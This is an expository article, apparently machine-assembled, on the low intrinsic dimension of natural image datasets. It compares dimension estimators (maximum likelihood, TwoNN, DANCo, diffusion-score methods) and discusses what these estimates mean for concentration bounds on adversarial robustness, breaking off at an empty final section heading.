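# The low intrinsic dimension of natural image datasets and what it does to concentration bounds on adversarial robustness

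## What do intrinsic dimension and concentration of measure mean for images?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "ox" or "traffic light". Even a classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs can switch its label after a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In 2018 several groups proved theorems that seemed to make adversarial examples unavoidable, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value, almost every point lies close to the border of its class. The theorems assume, in different ways, that the data spread out over many dimensions, but photographs seem to vary in far fewer, only a few dozen by some estimates.

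### Pixel space and the data manifold

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. With these values as coordinates, the image is a single point in a 784-dimensional space. The number of values is the *ambient dimension*, n. It is 784 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 32 × 32 pixels and three values per pixel. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it is 150,528 at the usual size of 224 × 224. When the values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the set of all possible images is an n-dimensional cube, the pixel cube.

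Nearly every point in that cube is an image that looks like random noise. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) repeat two observations from a standard textbook to support the idea that photographs occupy only a thin part of the cube. Randomly chosen pixel values hardly ever form a meaningful picture, and every photograph has close neighbours that are also photographs, such as the same picture with slightly different brightness or contrast. Researchers usually make this idea precise by assuming that the images lie on or near a manifold, though Pope and colleagues note that this hypothesis is controversial.

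A manifold generalises smooth curves and surfaces. Near any of its points it looks like flat space with d dimensions, so d numbers are enough to specify a position on it. The surface of the Earth is a manifold with d = 2 in a space of n = 3 dimensions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines the *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset as the dimension d of the manifold on which the data lie, here called the *data manifold*. The *codimension*, n − d, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold.

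A popular test case is a set of 698 greyscale images of a face sculpture, each 64 × 64 pixels, so n = 4,096. The images differ only in the camera's horizontal angle, its vertical angle and the direction of the light. These three settings determine all 4,096 pixel values, so d = 3 and the codimension is 4,093. Moving the light slightly changes the image but keeps it on the manifold (an *on-manifold* perturbation), while adding faint speckle creates an image that no camera and light settings could produce (an *off-manifold* perturbation).

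This count does not depend on resolution. A camera with ten times as many pixels along each side would multiply n by a hundred and leave d at 3. Experiments roughly confirm this. *Local Linear Regression on Manifolds and its Geometric Interpretation* (2012) reports an estimate of 3 for the same faces shrunk to 7 × 7, 14 × 14 and 21 × 21 pixels, and 4 at 28 × 28. The faces vary in the same ways at every size, so the 4 shows that an estimator working from a few hundred points on a curved surface can miscount. At the full 64 × 64, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tabulate estimates from 3.5 to 25.7, depending on the method.

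Nobody can list the settings that generate ImageNet, so we have to estimate its intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues put it between 26 and 43. Even if the true dimension is ten times higher, it is a tiny fraction of the 150,528 pixel values in a 224×224 RGB image.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and ε is the largest distance the adversary may move the picture. This distance is most often Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), written ℓ2. A common alternative, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the standard measures of an attack's strength. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses ε = 10 for its illustrations. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, an ℓ2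 distance of 10 changes each pixel value by about 2.6 percent of its range.

That leaves the question of what the adversary has to achieve, and here the theorems part ways. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the competing definitions by asking what each one compares with the classifier's label for x′:

- Under the *error region* definition, the attack succeeds if the label differs from the true label of x′. The classifier has to be wrong at the changed point.
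- Under the *prediction change* definition, it succeeds if the label differs from the one the classifier gave to x. The truth plays no part.
- Under the *corrupted instance* definition, it succeeds if the label differs from the true label of x.

For most photographs and small ε, the choice among the three conditions makes no difference. They are equivalent if the classifier labels x correctly and the small change does not alter the true label.

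A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples at any ε under the error region definition, because it has no error region, but it still has many under the prediction change definition. Any classifier that uses at least two labels has a border between them, and an image just short of the border has a neighbour with a different label, even if the border is exactly where it should be. For example, one more speck of ink can turn a handwritten 4 whose top is almost closed into a real 9. A theorem about error regions must therefore assume that the classifier already makes some mistakes, while a theorem about prediction change need not. Diochnos and colleagues analysed a simple learning problem under each definition, got significantly different answers, and recommended the error region definition as the default.

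Whichever definition they use, researchers in this field try to prove that, for any classifier, at least a certain share of inputs are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within ε. Such a theorem is a *vulnerability bound*.

### Why half a sphere is nearly all of it

The *ε-expansion* of a set A of points, written A_ε, consists of A together with every point within distance ε of A. If A is the set of images that a classifier gets wrong, then A_ε contains exactly the images that are already misclassified or that an adversary with budget ε can push into error. A vulnerability bound gives the minimum size of A_ε for a given size of A.

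The *concentration function* records the worst case. Consider every set that holds at least half of the probability, expand each by ε, and note how much probability stays outside. The largest such remainder is α(ε). In symbols, with μ for probability,

α(ε) = 1 − inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }.

*Concentration of measure* means that α(ε) is close to zero even when ε is small compared with the typical distance between points. Any set containing half the measure then contains almost all of it once expanded by ε.

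The share of a sphere's surface that lies within a fixed distance of one hemisphere grows with the number of dimensions. On a three-dimensional globe of radius 1, the southern hemisphere and a belt extending 0.1 north of the equator together cover 55 percent of the surface. On the Earth, such a belt would end near 5.7° N. In 784 dimensions, the number for MNIST, the hemisphere and belt cover about 99.7 percent of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, they cover all but about two parts in a hundred million.

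A point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. No direction is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/n, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates. Its typical size is 0.58 for n = 3, where points lie all over the globe, but only 0.036 for n = 784, where almost every point lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. A hemisphere extended past the equator by about 2.3/√n covers 99 percent of the sphere. This distance is 0.083 for n = 784, 0.042 for n = 3,072 and 0.006 for n = 150,528.

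Of all the sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere is the least favourable for an adversary. A theorem of Paul Lévy's, which Shafahi and colleagues use, shows that any such set has an ε-expansion at least as large as a hemisphere's. A half made of scattered patches has a larger boundary, so it expands faster. For the sphere, α(ε) is therefore at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2), with distance measured along the surface.

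These widths are relative to a radius of 1, and the scale matters when comparing theorems. The diagonal of the pixel cube has length √n, so a fixed ε in pixel units becomes a smaller fraction of the diagonal as resolution rises, which is the same effect in different units.

### How geometry became a claim about classifiers

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*), built a dataset of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point is on. A neural network they trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with an attack that stays on the sphere, so every adversarial example is a valid data point. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average 0.18 from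 the random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 randomly drawn points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some may have existed.

They explained the result with an error region theorem. For any model that misclassifies a fixed share of the inner sphere, however small, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n. For a 1 percent error rate in 500 dimensions, their formula gives a limit of about 0.10. Networks with quite different architectures came close to this limit, which suggests that architecture doesn't cause the vulnerability on this dataset. But a sphere in 500 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 499, so experiments on this dataset can't show whether the ambient dimension n or the intrinsic dimension d is responsible.

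*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument beyond the sphere, using only the concentration function α of the data's space and the classifier's error rate. If the error rate exceeds α(b), an adversary with budget b can reach an error from more than half of all inputs, and a further budget b₂ leaves at most α(b₂) of them safe. Numerical bounds require a known concentration function, and many spaces have one, including the sphere, the Gaussian distribution and the uniform distribution on a cube. With distances scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart, α(b) in all of these falls at least as fast as a constant times exp(−k·b²·n), where k is another constant, so perturbations of order 1/√n are enough. The paper's appendix gives a version for prediction changes, which drops the assumption about the error rate and only requires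 the classifier to use more than one label to a reasonable extent.

Diochnos and colleagues show how strong the effect can be when the inputs are strings of n random bits. If a classifier errs on 1 percent of these strings, changing about 1.17√n bits in each is enough to raise its error to 50 percent. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 bits.

Two other papers from the same year used settings closer to images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function turns a vector of d random Gaussian numbers into a picture. They derived a bound, valid for every classifier, on the perturbation needed to change the prediction on such a picture. Shafahi and colleagues worked directly in the pixel cube and compared the new label with the original picture's true class. Their bound depends on a *density bound* U, the maximum of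 a class's probability density relative to the uniform density on the cube. If U is moderate, almost every picture in the class is vulnerable.

### The gap between the theorems and the data

None of these authors claimed to have proved anything about photographs. Diochnos and colleagues wrote that the bounds known at the time did not cover distributions that generate images, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether the space of images is concentrated to future work. In a preliminary test, Gilmer and colleagues found a discouraging example. They divided MNIST with a hyperplane perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1 percent of the images lay beyond it. The average distance from an image to that region was 6.59. A classifier whose errors filled exactly that region would be far harder to attack than the ordinary network they trained, which had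 an error rate of 0.7 percent and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. So the geometry of MNIST does not force errors to lie as close to the images as they do in practice.

The example works because digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most others. The theorems need either data that spread over many dimensions or a density that never gets too high. If ImageNet's 26 to 43 dimensions are the relevant ones, replacing 150,528 with 43 makes a width proportional to 1/√n about sixty times larger. The density condition looks no easier to meet. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, measured image classes at a range of resolutions and found that each occupies a share of pixel space that shrinks exponentially as n grows, so U grows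 rapidly. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume in this way, and noted that the impossibility theorems are vacuous unless the distribution is flat enough.

Even so, real classifiers are easy to fool. In the same experiments, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the resolution rose, and they leave open whether the data or the networks are the cause. If photographs have neither the large dimension nor the spread-out density that the theorems require, how much do the theorems still guarantee, and what explains the remaining vulnerability?

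## How is an image dataset's dimension estimated from distances between images?

The estimate of 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet comes from measuring the distances between images and their nearest neighbours in pixel space. If points are scattered evenly over a sheet of paper, doubling the radius of a circle makes it hold about four times as many points. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball makes it hold eight times as many. In d dimensions the factor is 2^d, regardless of how many coordinates describe each point. The rate at which the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image therefore gives d, without using the pixel count n.

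### The maximum-likelihood estimator

In 2004 Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this observation into one of the most widely used estimators. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux set out the derivation, which assumes that close to an image x in a dataset of N images, the data manifold is nearly flat and the density f of images on it is nearly constant. A ball of radius t around x then contains about N·f·V_d·t^d other images, where V_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1.

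Now let the ball grow. Levina and Bickel treat the entry of each new neighbour as an event in a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently of one another at a given average rate. The rate here is the derivative of the expected count:

λ(t) = N·f·V_d·d·t^(d−1).

Suppose that m neighbours turn up within radius R, at distances T1, T2, …, Tm. The log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to those distances) is

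ℓ = Σ log λ(Tj) − ∫ λ(t) dt, with the integral running from 0 to R.

The two unknowns are f and d. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives N·f·V_d·R^d = m, so the expected number of neighbours has to equal the observed number. Putting that into the derivative with respect to d makes every term containing V_d cancel, and what remains is

m/d = Σ log(R/Tj).

The unknown density has disappeared. In practice R is usually the distance Tk to the k-th neighbour, which leaves k − 1 neighbours inside the ball, and the estimate at x becomes

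d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(Tk/Tj) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

For example, with k = 3, suppose an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances 9.0, 9.5 and 10.0. The two logarithms are log(10/9.0) = 0.105 and log(10/9.5) = 0.051. Their average is 0.078, and its inverse gives an estimated dimension of about 12.8. If the distances were 5.0, 7.5 and 10.0, the estimate would be 2.0. The estimate is higher when the neighbours are at nearly equal distances. It depends only on the ratios between distances, so doubling every distance doesn't change it.

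The estimate from a single image is very noisy, because the formula returns an enormous number in the few places where the neighbours happen to be nearly equidistant. Levina and Bickel averaged the local estimates over the dataset, which under the Poisson model gives twice the true dimension at k = 3. Replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the formula removes this bias but not the noise. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of one corrected local estimate as d²/(k − 3), which is infinite at k = 3.

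David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed a better remedy in 2005, which is to average the inverses of the local estimates and invert the result at the end:

d̂ = [ (1/(N(k − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(Tk(xᵢ)/Tj(xᵢ)) ]⁻¹.

Under the model, the inverse of each local estimate has a mean of 1/d, whatever k is, so one extreme local estimate has little effect. Averaging these inverses and inverting the result also gives the maximum-likelihood estimate for the whole dataset if the images are treated as independent. Suppose a second image has neighbours at 8.0, 9.0 and 10.0, for a local estimate of 6.1. The ordinary average of 12.8 and 6.1 is 9.4, while averaging their inverses and inverting the result gives 8.2. In tests by Binnie and colleagues, this change helped most when neighbourhoods were small.

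### Two alternatives: TwoNN and local PCA

TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017, uses only the first two neighbours of each image. Under the same assumptions, the share of images for which the ratio T2/T1 is below μ is F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d), so −log(1 − F(μ)) = d·log μ. One sorts the observed ratios, plots the left side against log μ, and fits a line through the origin, whose slope estimates d. Half of all images should have a ratio below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.055 for d = 13 and 1.017 for d = 40. The manifold has to be flat and the density constant only as far as the second neighbour, but noise distorts the smallest distances first.

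Local PCA estimates dimension from directions instead of distances. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most, and the variance along each. For the neighbours of one image on a flat patch of manifold, d of these variances are large and the rest are zero. Real neighbourhoods have no clear gap between large and small variances, so the user has to choose a threshold. A common rule, from 1971, counts every direction with more than 5 percent of the largest variance. When Binnie and colleagues applied eight rules to a curved 6-dimensional surface in 36-dimensional space, the estimates ranged from 5.3 to 11.1. The estimate also cannot exceed the number of neighbours used, because k neighbours span at most k directions around a point.

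Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight dimension estimators on 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. Six gave estimates between 7.9 and 13.0, including maximum likelihood (9.0) and TwoNN (13.0). Local PCA gave 15.4. A version of local PCA corrected for curvature gave 84.7, although it had been among the most accurate methods on artificial surfaces. Its estimate is probably so high because it adds up small amounts of variance from hundreds of pixel directions.

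### Estimates for seven image datasets

Pope and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator, with MacKay and Ghahramani's averaging, to seven datasets. To make the computation feasible for the largest ones, they sampled images at random and searched the whole dataset for each sampled image's neighbours. Sampling this way does not change the expected result.

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
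|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The order of the datasets hardly depends on k. Only CelebA and CIFAR-100 change places.

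The estimates depend on k more than they should. If the assumptions held, averaging the inverses would give the same answer at every k, yet the CIFAR-10 estimate doubles between k = 3 and k = 20. Pope and colleagues refer to a known upward bias that grows with k, but the cause may be more mundane. For most of the datasets, the values in the table grow almost in proportion to (k − 2)/(k − 1), which is 0.5 at k = 3 and 0.95 at k = 20. This would happen if the computation used MacKay and Ghahramani's averaging with Levina and Bickel's k − 2, a correction meant for the other kind of average. The formula printed in the paper has k − 1, so this is only an inference from the numbers. Dividing out the factor gives about 14 for MNIST at every k, between 26 and 28 for CIFAR-10, and between 45 and 52 for ImageNet.

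Resolution may also complicate the comparison, since ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 pictures. Pope and colleagues also measured four datasets at 32 × 32 pixels, using randomly chosen pairs of classes instead of whole datasets. Over three settings of k, the estimates were 7.5 to 10.9 for MNIST, 8.5 to 13.2 for SVHN, 11.4 to 18.3 for CIFAR-10 and 15.4 to 21.6 for ImageNet. The datasets stayed in the same order, so ImageNet's estimate is not the highest merely because its pictures are larger. It is hard to tell how much of the fall in ImageNet's estimate comes from resizing, because the CIFAR-10 estimates also fell even though those pictures were already 32 × 32.

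Other estimators give different results, sometimes by a wide margin. GeoMLE, a variant of maximum likelihood that tries to correct for curvature and uneven density, estimated 96 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 25 for MNIST. TwoNN estimated 11 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for MNIST, which reverses their order, and a method based on path lengths through a network of neighbours gave 7 for both. Pope and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood because the other three were inaccurate on artificial images whose dimension was known to be about 10. That is a fair reason to trust maximum likelihood near 10 dimensions, but only weak evidence that it is accurate near 40.

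The odd TwoNN ranking may not be due to the method itself. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports TwoNN estimates for single classes of 12 and 15 for two MNIST digits, about 26 for CIFAR-10 birds and cats, and 31 and 36 for ImageNet koalas and butterflies. These rise from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, as one would expect. Pope and colleagues used different samples, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other, but a reversed ranking that depends on the sample or the fitting is weak evidence about the images.

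### Testing the estimator on pictures of known dimension

Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on pictures whose dimension they could limit. They made the pictures with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, which is a neural network that here turns a list of 128 random numbers, called latent entries, into a picture. If all but ten entries are fixed at zero, the set of pictures has dimension at most ten, because the network's operations cannot raise the dimension of what passes through them. With ten free entries, the estimates for pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, settled near 10. For several other subjects, including coffee, the estimates stayed below 10 at every k. The researchers suspected that the coffee pictures did not use all ten degrees of freedom.

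They then varied the number of free entries, with 10,000 basenji pictures each time:

| Free latent entries | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 5 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

The estimates follow the number of free latent entries reasonably well up to 16, begin to lag at 32, and do not rise between 64 and 128. With all 128 entries free, no setting of k gave an estimate above about 32. This may be because 10,000 pictures are too few to reveal more dimensions, or because BigGAN's basenji pictures vary in only about 30 ways. The number of free entries is only an upper bound on the true dimension, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

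In a second experiment, Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on a dataset whose dimension had a known lower bound. They added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images along a fixed set of directions in pixel space, drawing the noise once per image. Noise that varies independently in 256 directions makes the dataset at least 256-dimensional, but at k = 5 the estimate rose only from 21 to 27.6. It was 42.5 with 512 noise directions, 78.3 with 1,024, and 196.6 with 2,560. Smaller k gave even lower estimates. All of these estimates are too low by a factor of nine or more. The researchers attribute the error to a shortage of samples, and add that the ordinary differences between images may still outweigh the noise.

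At the same k, the estimate for ImageNet is 38, slightly lower than the estimate for a dataset that has at least 512 dimensions. ImageNet has over twenty times as many images as CIFAR-10, which should improve the estimate, but in high dimensions the extra images help surprisingly little.

### Why the estimates run low

The derivation assumed that the k nearest neighbours are close enough for the manifold to look flat and the density constant. How close are they? Suppose N images spread evenly over a d-dimensional region whose size we call 1. A ball of radius r contains roughly N·r^d of them, so the first neighbour appears at about

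r ≈ N^(−1/d).

For 60,000 images, the size of MNIST's training set, the distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.004 of the data's scale in two dimensions, 0.43 in 13 and 0.90 in 100. In 100 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is therefore almost as far away as anything else in the dataset, and the calculation no longer uses local distances. Reducing this distance to 0.43 in 100 dimensions would take about 6 × 10³⁶ images. If ImageNet's true dimension were 43, its roughly 1.3 million training images would have their nearest neighbours at about 0.72 of the data's scale.

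The estimate tends to be too low because part of a large ball extends beyond the region that contains the images, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r^d. Slower growth gives a lower estimate of the dimension. The error gets worse as d rises because more of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 75 percent of the volume of a 13-dimensional ball and more than 99.99 percent of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball.

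A sphere has no edge, but it curves back on itself, so in more than two dimensions the number of points within distance r still grows more slowly than r^d. With 500 points drawn evenly from a sphere and no noise, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux obtained maximum-likelihood estimates of 4.8 for 5 dimensions, 8.3 for 10 and 13.5 for 20. The shortfall grows from 4 percent to about a third, even though spheres are among the easiest surfaces to test. Binnie and colleagues found the same pattern across a larger set of test surfaces, where most methods worked well up to about six dimensions and poorly beyond that. Increasing the number of points from 625 to 5,000 improved the estimates only slowly.

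Estimates can also be too high. Binnie and colleagues found that overestimates are common for points sampled from sets of rotation matrices. Noise also raises estimates, because it adds small variations in every direction and affects the smallest distances most. In the experiments of Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, more data did not fix this. Photographs contain sensor noise, so their estimates could in principle be too high. But in the experiment with added noise, which used real photographs, the shortage of data lowered the estimates far more than the noise raised them.

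### Do newer estimators do better?

A guarantee that the estimate converges as the dataset grows does not solve the problem, since Levina and Bickel's estimator already has one. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) averages −log log(Tk/Tj) over the dataset. It proves that the average approaches log d plus a known constant, 0.577 for the first two neighbours, as the number of points goes to infinity. This holds for any distribution on a smooth manifold whose density stays between two positive limits.

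With a finite sample, the average rises more slowly than log d. Ong and colleagues therefore fit a slope and an intercept to simulated Gaussian data of the same sample size and use them to convert the average into a dimension. The fit depends on which dimensions are simulated. They simulated dimensions 1 to 20 for the standard test surfaces and 10 to 40 for most of the real datasets. An estimate of 30 for a set of photographs would then depend partly on the prior assumption that the dimension is between 10 and 40.

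DANCo, an older method, records the distances from each point to its neighbours and the angles between the lines joining them, because those angles become more alike as the dimension rises. It then simulates the same number of points in balls of different dimensions and picks the dimension that gives the most similar results. The simulated points are as sparse as the real ones, so much of the bias cancels. On 24 artificial surfaces, Huang and colleagues measured a mean error of 6.3 percent for DANCo, 11.1 percent for TwoNN and 18.8 percent for maximum likelihood.

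The cancellation works only if the data resemble a ball, and photographs differ from one in at least one important way, since some have much more contrast than others. Huang and colleagues imitated this variation by multiplying each point in a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud by its own random factor. DANCo's estimate fell from 71.9 to 22.8, although the true dimension was still 70. A modified version that ignores the average angle and keeps only how tightly the angles cluster gave 66.7.

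The two versions can disagree in the same way on real images. They agree on MNIST, giving about 20 for the digit 3, but for ImageNet koalas the original version gives 24.9 and the modified version 45.0. When the researchers adjusted every koala image to the same average brightness and contrast, the two versions gave 72.2 and 70.0. This adjustment is smooth, and it removes two degrees of freedom and cannot add any. If 70 is about right for the adjusted images, the unadjusted ones must have at least as many dimensions, and the estimate of 24.9 was far too low.

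Uneven curvature is another difficulty. *HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2025) tested estimators on surfaces that look the same from every point but bend more sharply in some directions than in others. On four of the five families of surfaces, almost every estimator did worse than on spheres of equal dimension. The mean error was 19 percent for maximum likelihood and 11.5 percent for TwoNN. DANCo, which came first in the other benchmark, overestimated the dimension of one family by a factor of more than six. Das and colleagues do not claim to have shown that uneven bending causes all of these errors, and their surfaces are still much more regular than any collection of photographs.

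### How much weight the estimates can bear

The claim that image data have far fewer dimensions than pixels is well supported. The method has a strong downward bias, but it does not return a small number for every dataset. CIFAR-10 with noise added in 2,560 of its 3,072 directions gave estimates between 136 and 197, depending on k, whereas the unaltered images gave 13 to 26. If ordinary photographs varied to a similar degree in most pixel directions, the estimate would have been several times higher. The method could still miss directions in which they vary only very slightly, since even adding noise in 256 directions barely changed the estimate.

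Pope and colleagues also found independent support for the ranking of datasets by measuring how many training images a neural network needs to reach a given accuracy. Learning theory ties this number to the intrinsic dimension of the data, not to the number of pixels. For BigGAN images of two dog breeds, the network needed more examples as the number of free latent entries rose from 16 to 128, but enlarging the images from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 with the latent count fixed made almost no difference. On real datasets, the order from easiest to hardest to learn largely matched the order of the estimated dimensions, although some learning curves crossed when there were few examples, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their estimates suggested.

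They found the same agreement with pictures of letters, to which they applied up to four changes (scaling, shifting, rotation and shearing). Each added change raised the estimate, from 3.2 with none to 9.4 with all four at k = 5, and the number of examples needed generally rose too. But the increases in the estimate shrank from 2.7 for the first change to 0.6 for the fourth, so the estimator is better for ranking two datasets by dimension than for measuring the difference between them.

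The estimated values are reliable only at the low end. MNIST's estimates lie in the range where the method roughly recovers the correct dimension of BigGAN images. Above about 20, the method starts to underestimate, and an estimate in the 40s could come from a dataset with several hundred dimensions. ImageNet's estimate of 43 is therefore best read as a rough minimum. Methods based on diffusion models, which do not rely on neighbours, do give much larger estimates.

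## Why do diffusion models give much larger estimates, and is there one dimension to find?

A diffusion model is an image generator that uses a neural network to remove noise. During training, the network receives pictures with random noise of varying strength and learns to recover the originals. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The network's corrections depend on which directions lead off the data manifold, so researchers can use them to estimate the manifold's dimension without comparing images with their neighbours. The resulting estimates are much higher, reaching 152 for MNIST, where maximum likelihood gives 13 or 14.

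### The score points back to the manifold

Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let p_σ be the density of the resulting noisy images. The *score* is the gradient of log p_σ, which points in the direction in which this density rises fastest. An identity known as Tweedie's formula, which Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, use as their starting point, links the score to denoising:

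σ² · ∇log p_σ(y) = E[x | y] − y.

Here y is a noisy image, and E[x | y] is the average of the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is given y. This average is the estimate of x with the smallest mean squared error, so a network that denoises well lets us compute the score.

With very little noise, only clean images close to y could have produced it. Their average then lies almost exactly at the nearest point of the manifold, so the score points toward that point, almost perpendicular to the surface. For example, suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane. At height h above the axis, the vertical part of the score is −h/σ², which has a size of about 1/σ because h is typically about σ. The horizontal part is the slope of the log density along the axis, and it does not grow as σ shrinks. At σ = 0.01, the vertical part is about 100, so a horizontal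 slope of 1 tilts the score only about half a degree from vertical.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that the same happens near any smooth, compact manifold if the density on it is smooth and never zero. The angle between the score and the perpendicular goes to zero as the noise does. The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on the manifold.

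### Counting the perpendicular directions

Stanczuk and colleagues turned this result into an estimator that works on one image at a time:

1. Make 4n copies of the image and add faint random noise to each. An image with 784 pixels needs 3,136 copies.
2. Compute the score at each noisy copy with the trained network, and put the resulting vectors side by side in a matrix.
3. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of n perpendicular directions.
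4. Sort the singular values from largest to smallest and find the largest drop. The number of values before the drop estimates the codimension, and subtracting it from n gives the dimension.

They tested the method on artificial 32 × 32 pixel images of known dimension. One set shows squares with fixed positions and independently varying brightness, so the dimension equals the number of squares. The other shows blurred blobs with fixed centres and varying widths.

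| Pictures | True dimension | Score method | Maximum likelihood, k = 5 | Maximum likelihood, k = 20 | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 10 | 11 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 10 |
| Squares | 20 | 22 | 15.0 | 14.4 | 20 |
| Squares | 100 | 100 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 78 |
| Blobs | 10 | 12 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 10 |
| Blobs | 20 | 21 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 20 |
| Blobs | 100 | 98 | 39.7 | 35.3 | 18 |
| MNIST | unknown | 152 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 38 |

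The score method is accurate to within two dimensions on all six artificial sets. Maximum likelihood gives estimates of 34 to 40 for the 100-dimensional sets, close to the 38 to 43 that Pope and colleagues found for ImageNet at k = 5 and above. On MNIST, the score method gives 66 for the digit 1, 100 for the 7, 148 for the 8, 152 for the 9, and between 107 and 131 for the other digits.

The table suggests that the downward bias of maximum likelihood doesn't explain the whole gap on MNIST. A true dimension of 20 gives maximum-likelihood estimates of 14 to 16, slightly above the MNIST values. If MNIST varied as evenly as the artificial pictures, correcting for the bias would put it just below 20. Uneven density could account for some of the rest. On a 10-dimensional sphere with points crowded into one region, Stanczuk and colleagues saw the maximum-likelihood estimate fall from 9.6 to between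 4 and 5.4, roughly a factor of two, but the gap on MNIST is a factor of ten. DANCo, which corrects for sparse samples by simulation, also gives only about 20 for the digit 3, where the score method gives 120.

An autoencoder uses one network to compress a picture into a short list of numbers and another to reconstruct the picture from that list. As an independent check, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders with lists of different lengths on MNIST. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at lengths of 14 and 38, and it levelled off near 152.

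This is better evidence against 14 than for 152. Even a perfect autoencoder can need more numbers than the manifold has dimensions. A circle is one-dimensional, but a single number can't give each of its points a different label without a jump somewhere. Hassler Whitney proved that 2d numbers are always enough for a smooth d-dimensional manifold. A perfect autoencoder for 14-dimensional data would therefore need at most 28 numbers, and the error should have stopped falling before 38. By the same theorem, a curve that levels off near 152 is compatible with any dimension from about 76 to 152. Real autoencoders are also imperfect, so using more numbers may simply make the data easier to encode.

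### Is the largest estimate the right one to report?

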